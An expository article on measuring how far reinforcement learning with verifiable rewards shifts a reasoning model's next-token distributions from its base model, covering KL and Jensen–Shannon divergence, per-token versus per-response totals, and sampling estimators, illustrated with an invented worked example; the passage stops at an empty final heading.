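# Measuring how far reinforcement learning moves a reasoning model from its base model's token distributions

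## What is being compared: two models scoring the same text

A large language model is a program that continues text. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of writing, and developers then train it further for particular purposes. For mathematics and programming, much of this later training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems, a checker marks the answers, and the training procedure makes the kind of writing that led to correct answers more likely. RL often raises scores on mathematics benchmarks a great deal, but it is much less clear what changes in the model's writing produce the rise. One way to find out is to measure how far the trained model's probabilities at each token have moved from those of the model before RL.

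### Next-token distributions

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, usually tens of thousands long or more. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution. A sampling routine picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end. A model's distribution at each position depends only on the prefix, which consists of the prompt and all earlier response tokens.

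The probability of a whole response is just the product of these steps. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ whose token at position $t$ is $y_t$,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$, and $\pi$ for the model (the letter comes from "policy", the RL word for a rule that chooses actions). Nothing else goes into it. So if two models gave the same next-token distribution after every possible prefix, they would write the same responses equally often under the same sampling settings, and any difference in their behaviour has to show up in some next-token distribution somewhere. The "somewhere" is the hard part. There are far too many prefixes to check, and every study has to pick some.

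The top token at a position is the one with the highest probability. A model that always emits its top token decodes greedily; more often the routine draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. Entropy describes how spread out the distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v),$$

with the sum running over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that is certain of the next token has entropy 0, and one that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has entropy 0.69. Low entropy means a confident model, whether or not the confidence is justified.

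### What RL with verifiable rewards does

A base model is the pretrained model from which RL starts. It has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. We call the model produced by training it with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the RL model. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024).

In each round of RLVR, the current model writes several responses to a problem with a known answer. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one and returns a reward, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the rewarded responses more probable and those of the others less probable. The adjusted model writes the responses for the next round. RLVR supplies no worked solutions, so the model learns only from text it generated itself.

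Three algorithms come up often. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which gives no further credit in each round for changing a token's probability beyond a limit, typically 20% up or down. When applied to language models, PPO also needs a second network to estimate how well a response is going. GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network and compares each response with the others in its group. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. *DAPO* (ByteDance and Tsinghua University, 2025) modifies GRPO by raising the upper limit from 20% to 28%, so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can rise faster, and by skipping problems on which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

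Two features of these algorithms matter for measuring distance. First, the basic form of GRPO gives every token in a response the same weight, whether it is part of a decisive step or just a comma, so the reward doesn't indicate which tokens to change. Second, the limit on each round restricts only how far the model moves from where it was just before that round, so it doesn't cap how far the model can move from the base model over hundreds of rounds.

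A KL penalty does address the total distance. This optional deduction grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO includes it as standard. *DAPO* leaves it out, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point and does not need the restriction. The reference is usually the model from which RL started, but the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* replaces it with the current model at the start of each iteration, so a small penalty in such a run does not imply a small distance from the original starting model.

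The starting model also matters. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) describes RLVR as typically starting from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training to imitate given texts. *Tulu 3* mostly started from models that had also had preference training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, *Tulu 3* reached the same training reward from an SFT model as from a preference-tuned one, but with the same penalty setting, the SFT model moved further from its starting point. Much of the change attributed to RL may therefore be change that an earlier training stage had not already made.

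### Scoring one response with both models

When two models each answer the same question, their responses can be compared token by token only until they first differ, which happens almost at once. After that, their prefixes differ, and the token at a given position in one response has no particular relation to the token at that position in the other.

Researchers therefore fix a single response and run both models over it. If the stored response has 1,000 tokens, each model reads the prompt and the response and, at each position in the response, returns a next-token distribution given the prompt and the stored tokens before that position. Neither model generates any text. This gives 1,000 pairs of distributions. The prefix is identical within each pair, so any difference comes from the models. Both models have the same vocabulary because the RL model was trained from the base model, so their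 probabilities can be compared token by token.

Papers differ in which model writes the scored text. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, scores responses written by the RL model, which measures how the base model would have to change to write them. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), by Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, uses responses written by the base model and records which token the RL model would have ranked first at each step. The two comparisons measure different things. Because the responses in the second follow the base model's habits, the RL model's distributions may be measured in contexts it rarely reaches when it writes its own responses.

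From the pairs of distributions, or from parts of them, come the four measures that this literature relies on:

- KL divergence is the average log-probability ratio between two distributions, taken over draws from the first, and it depends on which of the two comes first.
- The perplexity of RL outputs under the base model is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that the base model gives to text from the RL model.
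- The disagreement rate is the share of positions at which the two models' top tokens differ.
- Base rank is the place of a token, usually the one the RL model chose, in the base model's ordering by probability, with 1 for the most likely.

KL divergence uses every probability in both models' distributions. Perplexity uses only the base model's probability for the token that appears in the text, and the disagreement rate depends only on which token each model ranks as most probable.

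### Earlier uses of the comparison

KL divergence entered this field as a brake. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. The reward came from a second model that had learned to predict human judgments. Following earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, they subtracted a penalty from that reward:

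$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the learned reward, $\pi$ the model in training, $\rho$ the model before RL, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the responses that $\pi$ writes, the logarithm is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\rho$. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, an implementation often spreads the penalty over the response, charging each token for the difference between its two log-probabilities.

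Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty: it kept the model's output varied, kept the text within the range where the learned reward could be trusted, and, in the style tasks, kept the continuations coherent and on topic. When they allowed a larger divergence, the reward went up and the text became less natural. Replacing the learned reward with an answer checker largely removes the concern about trusting the reward. A checker can have loopholes too, but it doesn't become unreliable merely because the writing looks unfamiliar. This helps explain why some RLVR recipes omit the penalty. Researchers still use the divergence as a measurement.

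Comparing models position by position has a separate precedent in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, where Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) studied what chat training does to a base model. They had the chat model answer 1,000 queries greedily, ran the base model over the answers, and sorted every token by its rank in the base model's predictions. "Unshifted" tokens ranked first, "marginal" ones second or third, and "shifted" ones lower. For Llama 2, a model family from Meta, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. That leaves 7.8% shifted, slightly more than the 5% to 7% the paper reports across the three model pairs it tested, but the rough size is not in doubt. The shifted tokens were mostly matters of style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember", and the openings of apologies and refusals. The gap between the two models also narrowed as an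 answer went on.

Lin and colleagues concluded that chat training is largely superficial and changes how a model expresses knowledge that the base model already has. That was a reasonable reading of the three model pairs they compared, in two of which the chat model had been trained with SFT alone. It does not necessarily apply to RLVR, because we would not ordinarily expect a change in style to enable a model to solve competition mathematics.

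### Few changed tokens and large gains

The same kind of comparison for RLVR shows that training rarely changes the most likely token, which looks hard to reconcile with how much it can raise accuracy. Akgül and colleagues report that the most likely token changes at roughly 1% to 4% of positions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, report about 4% for a training run that nearly doubled average accuracy, from 10.00% to 19.32%, on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

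Akgül and colleagues take this as evidence that RL selects among continuations the base model already had and teaches it nothing new. Earlier work described by Zhang and colleagues also supports this view. It found that base models catch up with their RL-trained counterparts when both get enough attempts at each problem, which suggests that the base models could already produce the correct solutions. Other researchers think RL does teach new reasoning abilities, and Zhang and colleagues consider the question open.

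The share of changed tokens cannot settle the question alone, because each token becomes part of the prefix for everything after it. Suppose a solution takes the less likely branch at twenty points, and the base model gives that branch a probability of 0.2 each time. Each choice is unremarkable, but the chance that the base model makes all twenty is 0.2 to the twentieth power, or about one in a hundred trillion. Real problems have many routes to the answer, so this figure badly overstates how hard it would be for the base model to solve one. Still, RL can promote only tokens that the base model rated plausible and produce a response that the base model would practically never have written.

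The argument for dropping the KL penalty calls for similar caution. *Sparse but Critical* found near-zero divergence at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with DAPO, which has no such penalty. But the remaining positions, up to 17%, would number several hundred in a response of a few thousand tokens. Whether that counts as "far" depends on which measure one uses and how one averages it.

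### An example with invented numbers

A small example with invented numbers can be used to compare the measures. A solution to a mathematics problem includes a stretch of 100 token positions. At 24 of them, a new sentence is about to start and the base model is uncertain. It assigns a probability of 0.70 to "So", which would continue to a conclusion, and 0.20 to "Wait", which would begin a second look at the work. RL changes this distribution in one of two ways.

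| Next token | Base model | RL model at a switching position | RL model at a sharpening position |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Wait | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| But | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| other | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

At a switching position, the top token changes from "So" to "Wait". At a sharpening position, it remains "So", but the RL model assigns it a much higher probability than the base model does. If we treat "other" as a single token to simplify the arithmetic, the base model has an entropy of 0.85 nats at each of these 24 positions.

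Of the 100 positions, 4 are switching positions and 20 are sharpening positions. At the other 76, the two models give identical distributions with an entropy of 0.05 nats. This might happen halfway through a word or an equation, where only one continuation makes much sense.

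## KL divergence, per token and per response

In the invented example, the two models differ at 24 of the 100 positions. KL divergence (the letters stand for Kullback and Leibler, two statisticians) turns each of these differences into a number of nats. For two next-token distributions $p$ and $q$ after the same prefix,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The logarithm compares the probabilities the two models assign to token $v$, and the factor $p(v)$ weights that comparison by how often the first model would sample the token. KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit.

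### What each direction punishes

KL divergence averages the log-probability ratio using the first model's probabilities, so swapping the models gives a different number. KL(RL, base) is large when the RL model often picks tokens that had low probability under the base model. Tokens that the RL model almost never picks add little to this value, even if the base model picked them often. KL(base, RL) is large when the RL model gives almost no probability to tokens that the base model picked often.

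At a switching position, RL raises the probability of "Wait" from 0.20 to 0.95, which contributes 0.95 × log(0.95/0.20) = 1.48 nats to KL(RL, base). The other tokens all became less likely and together subtract 0.14, so the total is 1.34 nats. In KL(base, RL), the largest term comes from "So", which fell from 0.70 to 0.04 and contributes 0.70 × log(0.70/0.04) = 2.00 nats. "But" and "other" add 0.25 and "Wait" subtracts 0.31, so the total is 1.94 nats.

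The two directions differ by a larger ratio at a sharpening position. "So" is still the most likely token there, and RL has only made it more likely, so KL(RL, base) is only 0.28 nats. KL(base, RL) is 0.61 nats, because the probability of "Wait" fell from 0.20 to 0.01, and that drop alone contributes 0.60. KL(base, RL) is therefore more useful for checking whether RL has removed alternatives that the base model would sometimes sample.

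| Kind of position | Number | KL(RL, base) | KL(base, RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 4 | 1.34 | 1.94 |
| Sharpening | 20 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Unchanged | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over all positions | 100 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The sharpening positions also show that two models can have the same top token and still assign different probabilities. Xing, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the same point about models that process images as well as text in *Boosting Reasoning in Large Multimodal Models via Activation Replay*. They therefore prefer KL divergence, computed as KL(base, RL), to comparing top predictions.

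The names "forward" and "reverse" are ambiguous. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, call KL(RL, base) the forward divergence. Elsewhere in machine learning, "forward" usually means that the fixed target distribution comes first, so anyone who treats the base model as the target would use the name for KL(base, RL). It is safer to check which model's probabilities weight the log ratios in the formula.

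### From positions to whole responses

So far the divergence compares two distributions over the next token. The same definition works for distributions over entire responses, and *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines the divergence between two language models this way. The sum then runs over every string the models could write, and there are infinitely many, so nobody can evaluate it directly for a large neural model.

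But a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models is a sum over positions:

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Now average both sides over responses that the RL model writes. The left side becomes the KL divergence between whole responses. On the right, take one position and hold its prefix fixed. The RL model draws the next token from its own distribution, so the average of the log ratio over that draw is exactly the per-position KL(RL, base). Averaging over prefixes as well gives the chain rule:

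$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

The KL divergence of whole responses is the expected sum of the per-position divergences along text drawn from the first model. This holds even when positions depend on one another and responses differ in length. To handle different lengths, the proof in *Sparse but Critical* assumes that after a response ends, both models keep emitting the end token forever with probability 1, so the extra positions add nothing to the sum.

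In the example, the sum over the 100 positions is 4 × 1.34 + 20 × 0.28, or about 11 nats, which is 0.11 nats per token. If a 6,500-token response from the RL model has the same average per token, its total is about 710 nats. That length is realistic, since the RL model that Zhang and colleagues studied averaged 6,504 tokens per response on AIME problems.

### Small per token, large per response

Both figures are correct, and they support different statements.

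With a mean KL divergence of 0.11 nats per token, the two models usually make similar predictions given the same prefix. The change is small in the sense that a token drawn from the RL model is, in the geometric mean, only about 12% more probable under that model than under the base model.

A total of 710 nats means that the typical response from the RL model is about $10^{308}$ times more probable under the RL model than under the base model, again in the geometric mean. The text is therefore enough to identify which model wrote it. At 0.11 nats per token, the expected log ratio reaches log 100, or odds of a hundred to one, after about 42 tokens. It is therefore also hopeless to sample from the base model and wait for this particular kind of response.

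A KL divergence of 710 nats per response does not imply that the base model can't solve the problem. Suppose the base model solves a problem one time in ten, and a trained model writes only the base model's correct solutions, in the same proportions. Each correct solution is now ten times as probable, so the KL divergence of the trained model from the base model is log 10, or 2.3 nats, for the entire response. That is enough to raise accuracy on the problem from 10% to 100%. 710 nats is about three hundred times as much, and the rest must come from other changes, such as in wording, layout, length or confidence, which the total does not distinguish.

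A response's total KL divergence grows with its length. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the base model's responses averaged 3,248 tokens, half as many as the RL model's. At the same 0.11 nats per token, the total would be about 360 nats for the base model's length and about 710 for the RL model's. The per-token mean, however, can fall as responses get longer. If training teaches a model to write out long calculations on which both models agree, the added tokens contribute almost nothing to the total but lower the mean, so the model can appear to have moved closer to its base just by writing more. Readers can convert one figure to the other only if the paper also gives the average response length.

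*Reasoning with Reinforced Functional Token Tuning* (2025) includes a training curve whose interpretation depends on whether KL divergence is totaled per response or averaged per token. In an RL run that started from an instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters, KL divergence from the initial model rose while responses got shorter and fell when they got longer again. The paper suggests that the KL penalty may have driven the lengths back up. If the curve shows a total per response, the model moved back toward its starting point as its responses got longer. If it shows a mean per token, the same fall could have come from the longer responses containing more routine text, on which the two models differ little.

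Per-token KL can be averaged over all tokens at once, or within each response first and then across responses. Suppose one response has 1,000 tokens at 0.20 nats each and another has 9,000 tokens at 0.05. Pooling all 10,000 tokens gives a mean of 0.065, while averaging the two response means gives 0.125, because the short response then counts as much as the long one. Only the pooled mean fits the chain rule. Multiplying it by the average length of 5,000 tokens gives 325 nats, the correct average total per response, whereas multiplying the other mean by that length gives 625. Averaging by response is reasonable if every response should count equally, but the result can't be multiplied by the average length to recover the average total.

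Summing the log ratios of just the tokens that appear in a single response gives only a rough estimate of the total KL divergence. Some of these ratios are negative. For example, when the RL model writes "So" at a switching position, the ratio is log(0.04/0.70), or −2.86. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) also notes that the variance of the sum grows with the length of the response, which makes the estimate noisier for long reasoning texts.

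### Whose text the models score

The chain rule requires prefixes generated by the model listed first in the divergence. Per-position values of KL(RL, base) therefore add up to a whole-response KL only along responses that the RL model generated. For KL(base, RL), the responses must come from the base model.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that a popular implementation of the KL penalty follows the gradient of KL(reference, policy) at each position, but on text generated by the policy (the model in training). Summing these per-position terms along such text does not give the divergence between whole responses in either direction.

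| Per-position measure | On RL-written text | On base-written text |
|---|---|---|
| KL(RL, base) | Adds up to the whole-response KL(RL, base) | Shows how far the RL model would depart from the base model in contexts the base model reaches |
| KL(base, RL) | Shows which of the base model's options the RL model has dropped in contexts the RL model reaches | Adds up to the whole-response KL(base, RL) |

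The mismatched combinations are legitimate, but they measure something different, and the results can differ greatly because the two models produce different contexts. Suppose every response has four switching positions, whichever option the model takes at each. The RL model writes "Wait" at all four in 81% of its responses, and the base model does so in 0.16%. A sample of base-written responses, however large, will therefore hardly reflect how RL changed the text that follows a fourth "Wait". Base-written text also contains false starts and odd formats that the RL model no longer produces. RL may have left the model's predictions there alone or altered them as a side effect, but in either case measuring them reveals little about how the RL model behaves in use.

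Wang and colleagues measured all four combinations. They trained Olmo and Qwen models with GRPO, sampled two responses per problem on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and averaged the divergence at each token position up to the 4,096th. Whichever model wrote the text, the divergence was largest at the opening of the response and then dropped sharply, so this pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of the text chosen. They conclude that the models largely agree after the opening when given the same preceding text. This is a fair description of single positions, but it does not mean that the opening accounts for most of the divergence over the whole response. In a hypothetical response where the first two tokens contributed 2 nats each and the next 4,000 contributed 0.01 each, the opening would contribute 4 nats and the rest 40.

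*Features as Rewards* (2026) computes only the matched combinations, KL(base, policy) on completions by the base model and KL(policy, base) on completions by the trained policy. Each figure is therefore averaged over text from the appropriate model, but the paper averages within each completion, over tokens in particular spans, and does not aim to estimate a total. Because the text and the direction change together, one can't tell from the two figures alone whether a difference between them reflects greater disagreement in one set of contexts or the change in weighting.

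Xing and colleagues measure a third case, in which the scored positions lie in the input, an image and a question, so neither model wrote the scored material. They read predictions from the models' intermediate layers as well as the last one, and found larger shifts where the starting model had low entropy. *Sparse but Critical*, which scores responses written by the RL model, found that most positions with little divergence had low entropy. These results need not conflict, because they describe different positions and different layers, but neither can be used in place of the other.

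### Jensen–Shannon divergence

*Sparse but Critical* does not use KL divergence for its main comparison. It uses Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two. With $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$,

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q, m).$$

At a switching position, the average of the two models' distributions assigns 0.37 to "So" and 0.575 to "Wait". The base model's divergence from this average is 0.30 nats and the RL model's is 0.37, so the JS divergence, which is the mean of the two, is 0.33. At a sharpening position, the JS divergence is 0.09. JS divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, because the average always assigns a token at least half the probability that either model does.

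The paper uses JS divergence because it is symmetric, bounded, and defined even when the two distributions do not cover the same tokens.

JS divergence is symmetric, so it avoids the choice of direction and the confusion over names. But it discards information, since a JS value of 0.09 doesn't show that the KL divergence at the sharpening position was twice as large from the base model's side. The choice of scored text still matters, because the same formula could give different results on responses written by the base model.

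Boundedness keeps a handful of extreme positions from dominating an average. The concern is real. *To Reason or to Fabricate*, which needed a training signal to keep a model distinguishable from one that takes shortcuts, rejected KL divergence partly because a model could drive it toward infinity just by choosing tokens that the other model thinks nearly impossible. But for a study of what RL has changed, those extreme positions may be the most interesting ones. Suppose the RL model is certain of a token, and consider how probable the base model thought it was:

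| Base model's probability for the token | KL(RL, base) | JS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.67 |
| 0.000001 | 13.82 | 0.69 |

The base model's probability falls by a factor of ten thousand between the last two rows. KL divergence triples, while JS divergence changes by less than 0.03. Above about 0.6 nats, JS divergence therefore barely distinguishes an unlikely token from one that the base model would practically never have written. *Sparse but Critical* examines that difference with separate counts of ranks and base-model probabilities.

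The argument about coverage is the strongest of the three because the study compares truncated distributions, which keep only the most probable tokens up to a total probability of 0.7. At a switching position, the base model would then keep only "So" and the RL model only "Wait". KL divergence would be infinite in both directions, while JS divergence would be 0.69, its maximum. JS divergence therefore stays usable, although its value at this position is twice what it was with the full distributions. Without truncation the argument is much weaker, because a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero.

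Another limitation of JS divergence, derived in the paper's appendix, is that per-position values do not add up to the divergence of whole responses. In the example they average 0.03 nats per token, which would total about 200 nats over 6,500 tokens, but the JS divergence between any two distributions, including those over whole responses, is at most 0.69 nats. The correct decomposition replaces the equal halves in the formula with weights that depend on the probability each model assigns to the prefix. Once the prefix makes clear which model generated it, nearly all the weight is on that model and later positions add almost nothing. An average JS value can therefore describe a typical position, but multiplying it by the response length gives a meaningless number.

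### What a mean hides

In the example, no position has a divergence near the mean of 0.11 nats. Seventy-six are at zero, twenty at 0.28 and four at 1.34. A model that moved by 0.11 nats at every position would have the same mean. So would a model that matched its base at 99 positions and diverged by 11 nats at the last, where it would be certain of a token that the base model gave a chance of about one in 60,000. The mean therefore can't distinguish between three quite different effects of training. General claims about how far a method moves a model often rest on averages of this kind. For example, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) finds that RL shifts token distributions less than SFT does.

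Percentiles distinguish the three cases. In the original example, the median is 0, the 95th percentile is 0.28 and the 99th is 1.34. In the uniform case, all three are 0.11. In the concentrated case, all three are 0 if the 99th percentile is taken as the 99th of the 100 sorted values. The divergence then appears only in the maximum or a histogram.

*Sparse but Critical* reports its results in this form, with log-scale histograms and percentile curves. Besides the DAPO model, the paper evaluated one trained with SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained recipe based on GRPO, and found near-zero JS divergence at more than 98% of positions. It also compared two DAPO runs on a smaller model, one with DAPO's upper clipping limit of 28% and the other with a limit of 20%. The 20% limit left more positions unchanged, but the upper percentiles of divergence were higher, so the model changed more at the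 positions where it did change. Which run moved further from the base model therefore depends on which part of the distribution is compared, and a single mean would hide this.

The paper also measured divergence over the course of one training run by scoring the final model's responses with successive earlier checkpoints. Because the prefixes stayed the same, any growth in divergence had to come from changes in the model. Divergence rose throughout training, and the 95th and 99th percentiles rose faster than the lower ones.

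The total is still needed alongside percentiles. For much of its analysis, *Sparse but Critical* calls a position highly divergent if its JS divergence exceeds 0.1. When JS divergence is computed on the full distributions, the four switching positions in the example exceed this threshold and the twenty sharpening positions, at 0.09, do not. Yet those twenty contribute 5.6 of the 11 nats of KL(RL, base), slightly more than half.

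## Estimating KL divergence from samples and truncated distributions

The values of 1.34 and 0.28 nats in the invented example come from sums over the whole vocabulary, which are easy to compute with four entries. Real vocabularies often have 100,000 tokens or more. With 100,000, a 6,500-token response involves 650 million probabilities per model, or 2.6 gigabytes at four bytes each, while the log-probabilities of just the tokens in the response take up 26 kilobytes. Many researchers keep only those log-probabilities and estimate the divergence from them. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, adds that this keeps the code simple, a reasonable choice when the divergence is only a diagnostic.

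### Three estimates from one token

Schulman's blog post compares three estimators, k1, k2 and k3. Suppose the RL model has drawn a token $v$, and let $r = \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v)/\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(v)$, with both probabilities taken after the same prefix. The estimates of KL(RL, base) are

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = (r - 1) - \log r.$$

k1 is the log-probability ratio itself. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over draws is the KL divergence, but a single value can be negative. k2 is never negative, and its average is close to the KL divergence when the two distributions are close, though in general it is biased. k3 adds $r - 1$ to k1. This term averages to zero, because weighting each ratio by the RL model's probability gives back the base model's probabilities, which sum to one. k3 is therefore unbiased as well, and it is never negative because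 $\log r$ never exceeds $r - 1$.

At a switching position in the example, the estimators give these values:

| Token drawn | Chance | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 95% | 1.56 | 1.21 | 0.77 |
| So | 4% | −2.86 | 4.10 | 13.64 |
| But | 0.5% | −2.77 | 3.84 | 12.23 |
| other | 0.5% | −1.39 | 0.96 | 1.61 |
| Average | | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.93 | 0.59 | 2.64 |

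The average of k2 matches here only by coincidence. At a sharpening position it is 0.12 nats, less than half the true 0.28.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was only 0.2%. With a true divergence of 0.5, the standard deviations of k1, k2 and k3 were 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true value, and the bias of k2 had grown to 25%. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2. In a small experiment, Tang and Munos found that k2 and k3 both had lower error than k1 with few samples, but that k2 fell behind with many, because more samples don't remove its bias.

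k3 loses its advantage at the switching position, where its standard deviation is almost three times that of k1. RL has made "So" much less likely there, so when the RL model does draw it, $r$ is 17.5 and k3 is 13.64. The other 95% of draws give 0.77, which is below the true KL divergence, and the rare large values raise the average to the correct value. k3 is also noisier at a sharpening position, with a standard deviation of 1.80 against 0.41 for k1. It is therefore a good choice where training has barely changed the model, but can be a poor one at the positions that matter most to a study of RL.

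Either unbiased estimator, k1 or k3, works for a mean over many tokens. If a 6,500-token response has the same mix of positions as the example, and the draws are independent, the estimate of its total KL (about 710 nats) has a standard deviation of about 21 nats with k1 and 78 with k3. Averaging over a few hundred responses removes most of this noise. Averaging doesn't correct a histogram or a percentile of per-position values, because each position contributes only one draw. At a sharpening position, k3 gives 0.05 in 98% of draws, so a histogram of k3 values would misplace nearly all of those positions. Counting how many positions changed therefore requires more than the sampled token's probability.

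KL figures from training logs need a further check, because the best estimator for a penalty may not be the best one for a measurement. A KL penalty works through its gradient, the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the gradient that results when a program differentiates each estimate directly, treating the sampled tokens as fixed. k2 has the right gradient but the wrong average value. k1 and k3 have the right average value, but k1's gradient averages to zero, and k3's is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(base, RL). *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested several configurations on a toy model with a known divergence and found an unbiased gradient only when k1 was part of the reward. A k2 value in a log may therefore misstate the distance even if k2 was a good choice for the penalty.

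### The draws must come from the right distribution

All of this assumes that the first model in the divergence generated the tokens. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* notes that k3 is still nonnegative on tokens from any other source but doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction. For example, when the base model writes the text, the k3 formula above averages 10.7 nats at a switching position, while KL(RL, base) is 1.34 nats and KL(base, RL) is 1.94.

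Sampling settings can cause the same problem less visibly. Many studies generate text with top-p sampling, which adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches p, discards the rest, and rescales the kept probabilities to sum to one. With p = 0.95, the RL model keeps only "Wait" at a switching position and writes it every time. If the researcher takes log-probabilities from the full distributions, k1 is always 1.56 and k3 is always 0.77, so neither averages to 1.34. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the ways recorded probabilities can differ from those that produced the text. Its remedy is to record the distribution the sampler drew from. That gives a valid estimate for the truncated sampler, which differs slightly from the model without truncation.

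### Summing over the vocabulary at sampled prefixes

Amini and colleagues remove the noise from the choice of token. The RL model still writes the responses, but they serve only as a source of prefixes. At each prefix, the estimator computes the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, and then adds up the positions. For $M$ responses $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(M)}$,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(\cdot \mid x, y^{(m)}_{<t}),\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y^{(m)}_{<t})\big).$$

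Statisticians call this step Rao–Blackwellization. It replaces the randomly drawn part of a quantity with its average when that average can be calculated. At a switching position, the result is 1.34 whether the response continues with "Wait" or "So", which leaves only the variation between prefixes. Amini and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than that of k1. The estimate also can't be negative, since every term is a true KL divergence.

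The estimator adds little computation because a language model already calculates its whole next-token distribution at every position. It needs an additional sum but no additional pass through the model. If both models run side by side, the program can keep only the resulting number for each position and doesn't need to store the full distributions. Storing only the sampled log-probabilities makes most sense when the models run at different times or on different machines.

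Amini and colleagues tested the new estimator on a GPT-2 model that had been fine-tuned on movie reviews. They trained it further on pairs of better and worse samples so that it would write positive reviews. They then drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts, which were two to eight tokens long. The final model's KL divergence from the model before this further training was 6.76 nats per response. With one response per prompt, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.16 using k1 and 0.11 using the new estimator. With ten responses per prompt, the figures were 0.05 and 0.03. The drop from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the variance, about the same effect as doubling the number of samples.

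They also applied the k3 formula to the probability ratio of whole responses, which gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The formula is unbiased in exact arithmetic, and they attribute the shortfall to numerical instability. The high variance came from rare negative reviews that the original model found much more probable than the trained one did, which is the problem with "So" on a larger scale. It is better to apply k3 token by token.

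The proof covers any two language models, but the improvement measured with GPT-2 on movie reviews may not be as large for a reasoning model solving competition problems. Those solutions are much longer than movie reviews, so more of the variation could come from the prefixes, which this method still samples at random.

### What truncation does to the numbers

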